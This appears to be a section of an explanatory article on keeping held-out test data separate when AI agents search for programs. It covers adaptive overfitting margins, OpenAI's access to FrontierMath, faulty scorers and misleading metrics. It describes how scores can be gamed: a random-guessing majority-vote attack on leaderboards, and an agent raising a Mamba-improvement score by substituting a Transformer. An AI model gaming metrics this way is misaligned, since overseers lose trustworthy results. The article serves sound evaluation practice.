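
Because the agent wrote each program in the search after seeing the earlier scores, the same formula has to count every program that the agent might have submitted. Counting only the 200 that it did submit (m = 200, n = 10,000) gives a margin of 2.1 points, which is invalid.

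An accuracy on 10,000 emails can take 10,001 values, and each value could lead the agent to write a different program next. By the 200th program, there are up to 10,001¹⁹⁹ possible histories of scores. A margin that accounts for all of them is about 30 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The random-guessing attack on contest leaderboards shows that the 2.1-point margin can fail. If the agent used 199 submissions for random guesses and submitted their majority vote as its 200th program, that program would score about 54.5% on the search emails. Its true accuracy would be 50%, so the error would be more than twice the supposed margin.

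An honest agent would probably cause much less overfitting, but the company would then be relying on experience with similar searches, not on the formula, to trust its scores. If the company wants a guarantee for the search itself, the keeper has to return less information. With one-bit feedback and a limit of seven improvements, the margin for 200 programs would be about 4 points.

The engineer may want to use the final test again after revising the agent's instructions. The next table gives the 95% margin for the latest program when each revision may depend on all earlier results.

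| Times opened | Keeper returns the exact score | Keeper returns only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 6.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 9.0 points | 3.2 points |

These are worst-case figures, and results from Kaggle contests suggest that ordinary revisions do less damage. The keeper still needs to log each time someone opens the test, because nobody can calculate the margin without that count. If the company uses the results to change how it designs its searches, it will also need new data to test the new design, as Weco would if it revised AIDE² based on its outside benchmarks.

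### When another organisation holds the data

A keeper of the held-out data who works for the same company as the researcher may be pressured to rerun the final test. An outside organisation can be more independent, but its contract determines how much it controls. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the benchmark that Epoch uses to test OpenAI's models.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and many contributing mathematicians did not know about the arrangement.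 Epoch has said that it should have been more open with them.

In a January 2025 statement on the LessWrong page *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that there was a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the FrontierMath material for training. A developer could keep such an agreement and still try several training methods, then choose the one whose model scores best on FrontierMath. Epoch doesn't suggest that OpenAI did this.

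Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later gave a more exact account of which problems and solutions OpenAI had, with separate scores for each part. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions and had not seen the other 20. The table shows how many problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved.

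| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is consistent with a leak, but its standard error is about 7.6 points. A holdout of 53 problems can reliably detect only a very large advantage.

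In Tier 4, the model did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, solving 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The held-out problems may be easier. Epoch could test this by comparing these gaps with those of another company's models. If only OpenAI's models showed a gap, OpenAI's access to the problems would be the more likely cause.

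Whoever controls the data also doesn't necessarily control the scoring. OpenAI ran its own FrontierMath tests of its o3 model without Epoch AI's involvement and got different results from Epoch's. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). To compare two scores for one model on the same benchmark, a reader has to find out who ran each test and how.

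According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to "a subset" of it. Access works differently for Epoch's newer benchmark, Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematical problems with programs, called verifiers, that check solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns this benchmark and sells access to the verifiers to any party. OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026.

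A buyer could privately run many attempts through the verifier. That would ruin an ordinary test set, but it matters much less here because the problems are unsolved, and any mathematical object with the required properties is a solution, however many attempts failed before it. The weak point is the verifier itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced a pilot version of this setup, warns that a verifier may accept an answer that falls short of what the mathematician intended. It also requires buyers to report any success to Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

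### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback is having less data for training. The company in the example can't train on the 20,000 emails it has set aside, and AIRA_2's agents had a fifth less training data for the same reason. If a member of staff needs half a minute to label each email, replacing a used final test of 5,000 emails also takes about 42 hours.

Separation also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. If a program scores 84% in the search and 76% on the selection emails, the engineer will want to read the emails it got wrong. Once she has read them and changed the program, those emails have become part of the search. The keeper could give her a few hundred selection emails to investigate and permanently remove them from the selection split. The remaining emails are still usable if she learns nothing else about them.

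Secrecy can also hide faults in the scorer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. A month later, Epoch released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Checks by expert mathematicians had missed these errors, and the limits on sharing the problems probably meant fewer people could spot them.

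Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left their ranking much the same. The old version must therefore have marked many correct answers wrong. Such errors do little harm to a ranking if they affect all models alike. They would do more harm in an automated search, which could discard a real improvement because the scorer's reference answer was wrong.

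A keeper can catch some faults by giving the scorer submissions whose results are known. In the email example, a file with all the correct labels should score 100%, and the same file with every label reversed should score 0%. A similar file of wrong answers would have exposed the AIRA_2 scoring function that reported zero error whatever the model predicted. Epoch AI tests its Open Problems verifiers in a similar way, using variants of the problems that have known solutions. Neither method will find a wrong label in the answer key, because the scorer treats that label as correct. Someone has to check a sample of the answers independently to find those errors.

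Final tests also become less useful when designers react to the results, and models can become too good for them. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4, AI systems had solved 20 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 at least once. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that they had solved every problem in the tier by September 2026, the last of them with GPT-6 Astra. Epoch now considers the tier saturated.

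First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses new problems every time so that its held-out data doesn't lose value through reuse. In October, 30 experts graded anonymised answers from five systems to ten problems. The project then published the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs, since it had no further need to keep them secret. However, ten problems give only a rough measurement. The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, a difference that could easily be luck. Results are also hard to compare over time, because one set may be harder than the next.

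### Problems that separation can't fix

The random split in the email example can't expose a method that relies on the web-form footer, because the footer appears in all three sets. One Scientist World task has the same limitation. It puts alternate images from each category into the visible and hidden tests, which can expose a method that fits particular images but not one that exploits how the images were collected. The agent that designed the task noted that holding out whole categories would be a stronger check but would need more data. In the email example, the keeper could hold out complaints that arrived by another route.

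A keeper also can't hide what is already public. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The answer was correct and nobody had leaked it, but the problem no longer tested quite what its author meant it to. Finding the right paper is also a useful skill, so whether this counts as a fault depends on what the benchmark is for.

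The hardest problem is a metric that measures the wrong thing. Lu and colleagues give the example of a task to improve Mamba, a type of neural network. An agent could raise the score by replacing Mamba with a Transformer, the more common type, but that would reveal nothing about how to improve Mamba. The gain would also appear on a hidden test, because the Transformer is more accurate. Scientist World therefore includes written rules about which changes count, and its scores can include a penalty for drawbacks such as a larger model. These rules only help if whoever writes them has thought of the relevant drawbacks. In Scientist World, AI agents write them, and no person reviews the tasks.

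The company could make the same kind of mistake with a simple percentage. Suppose 2% of its emails report a dangerous product. A program that misses every one of them can still be 98% accurate on both the selection emails and the final test. The company could give these emails more weight in the score, but first somebody has to notice that they matter more. The people who handle complaints are the most likely to know this, so the engineer should ask them before the search begins. Afterwards, they could check which desk each of a sample of new complaints reached.
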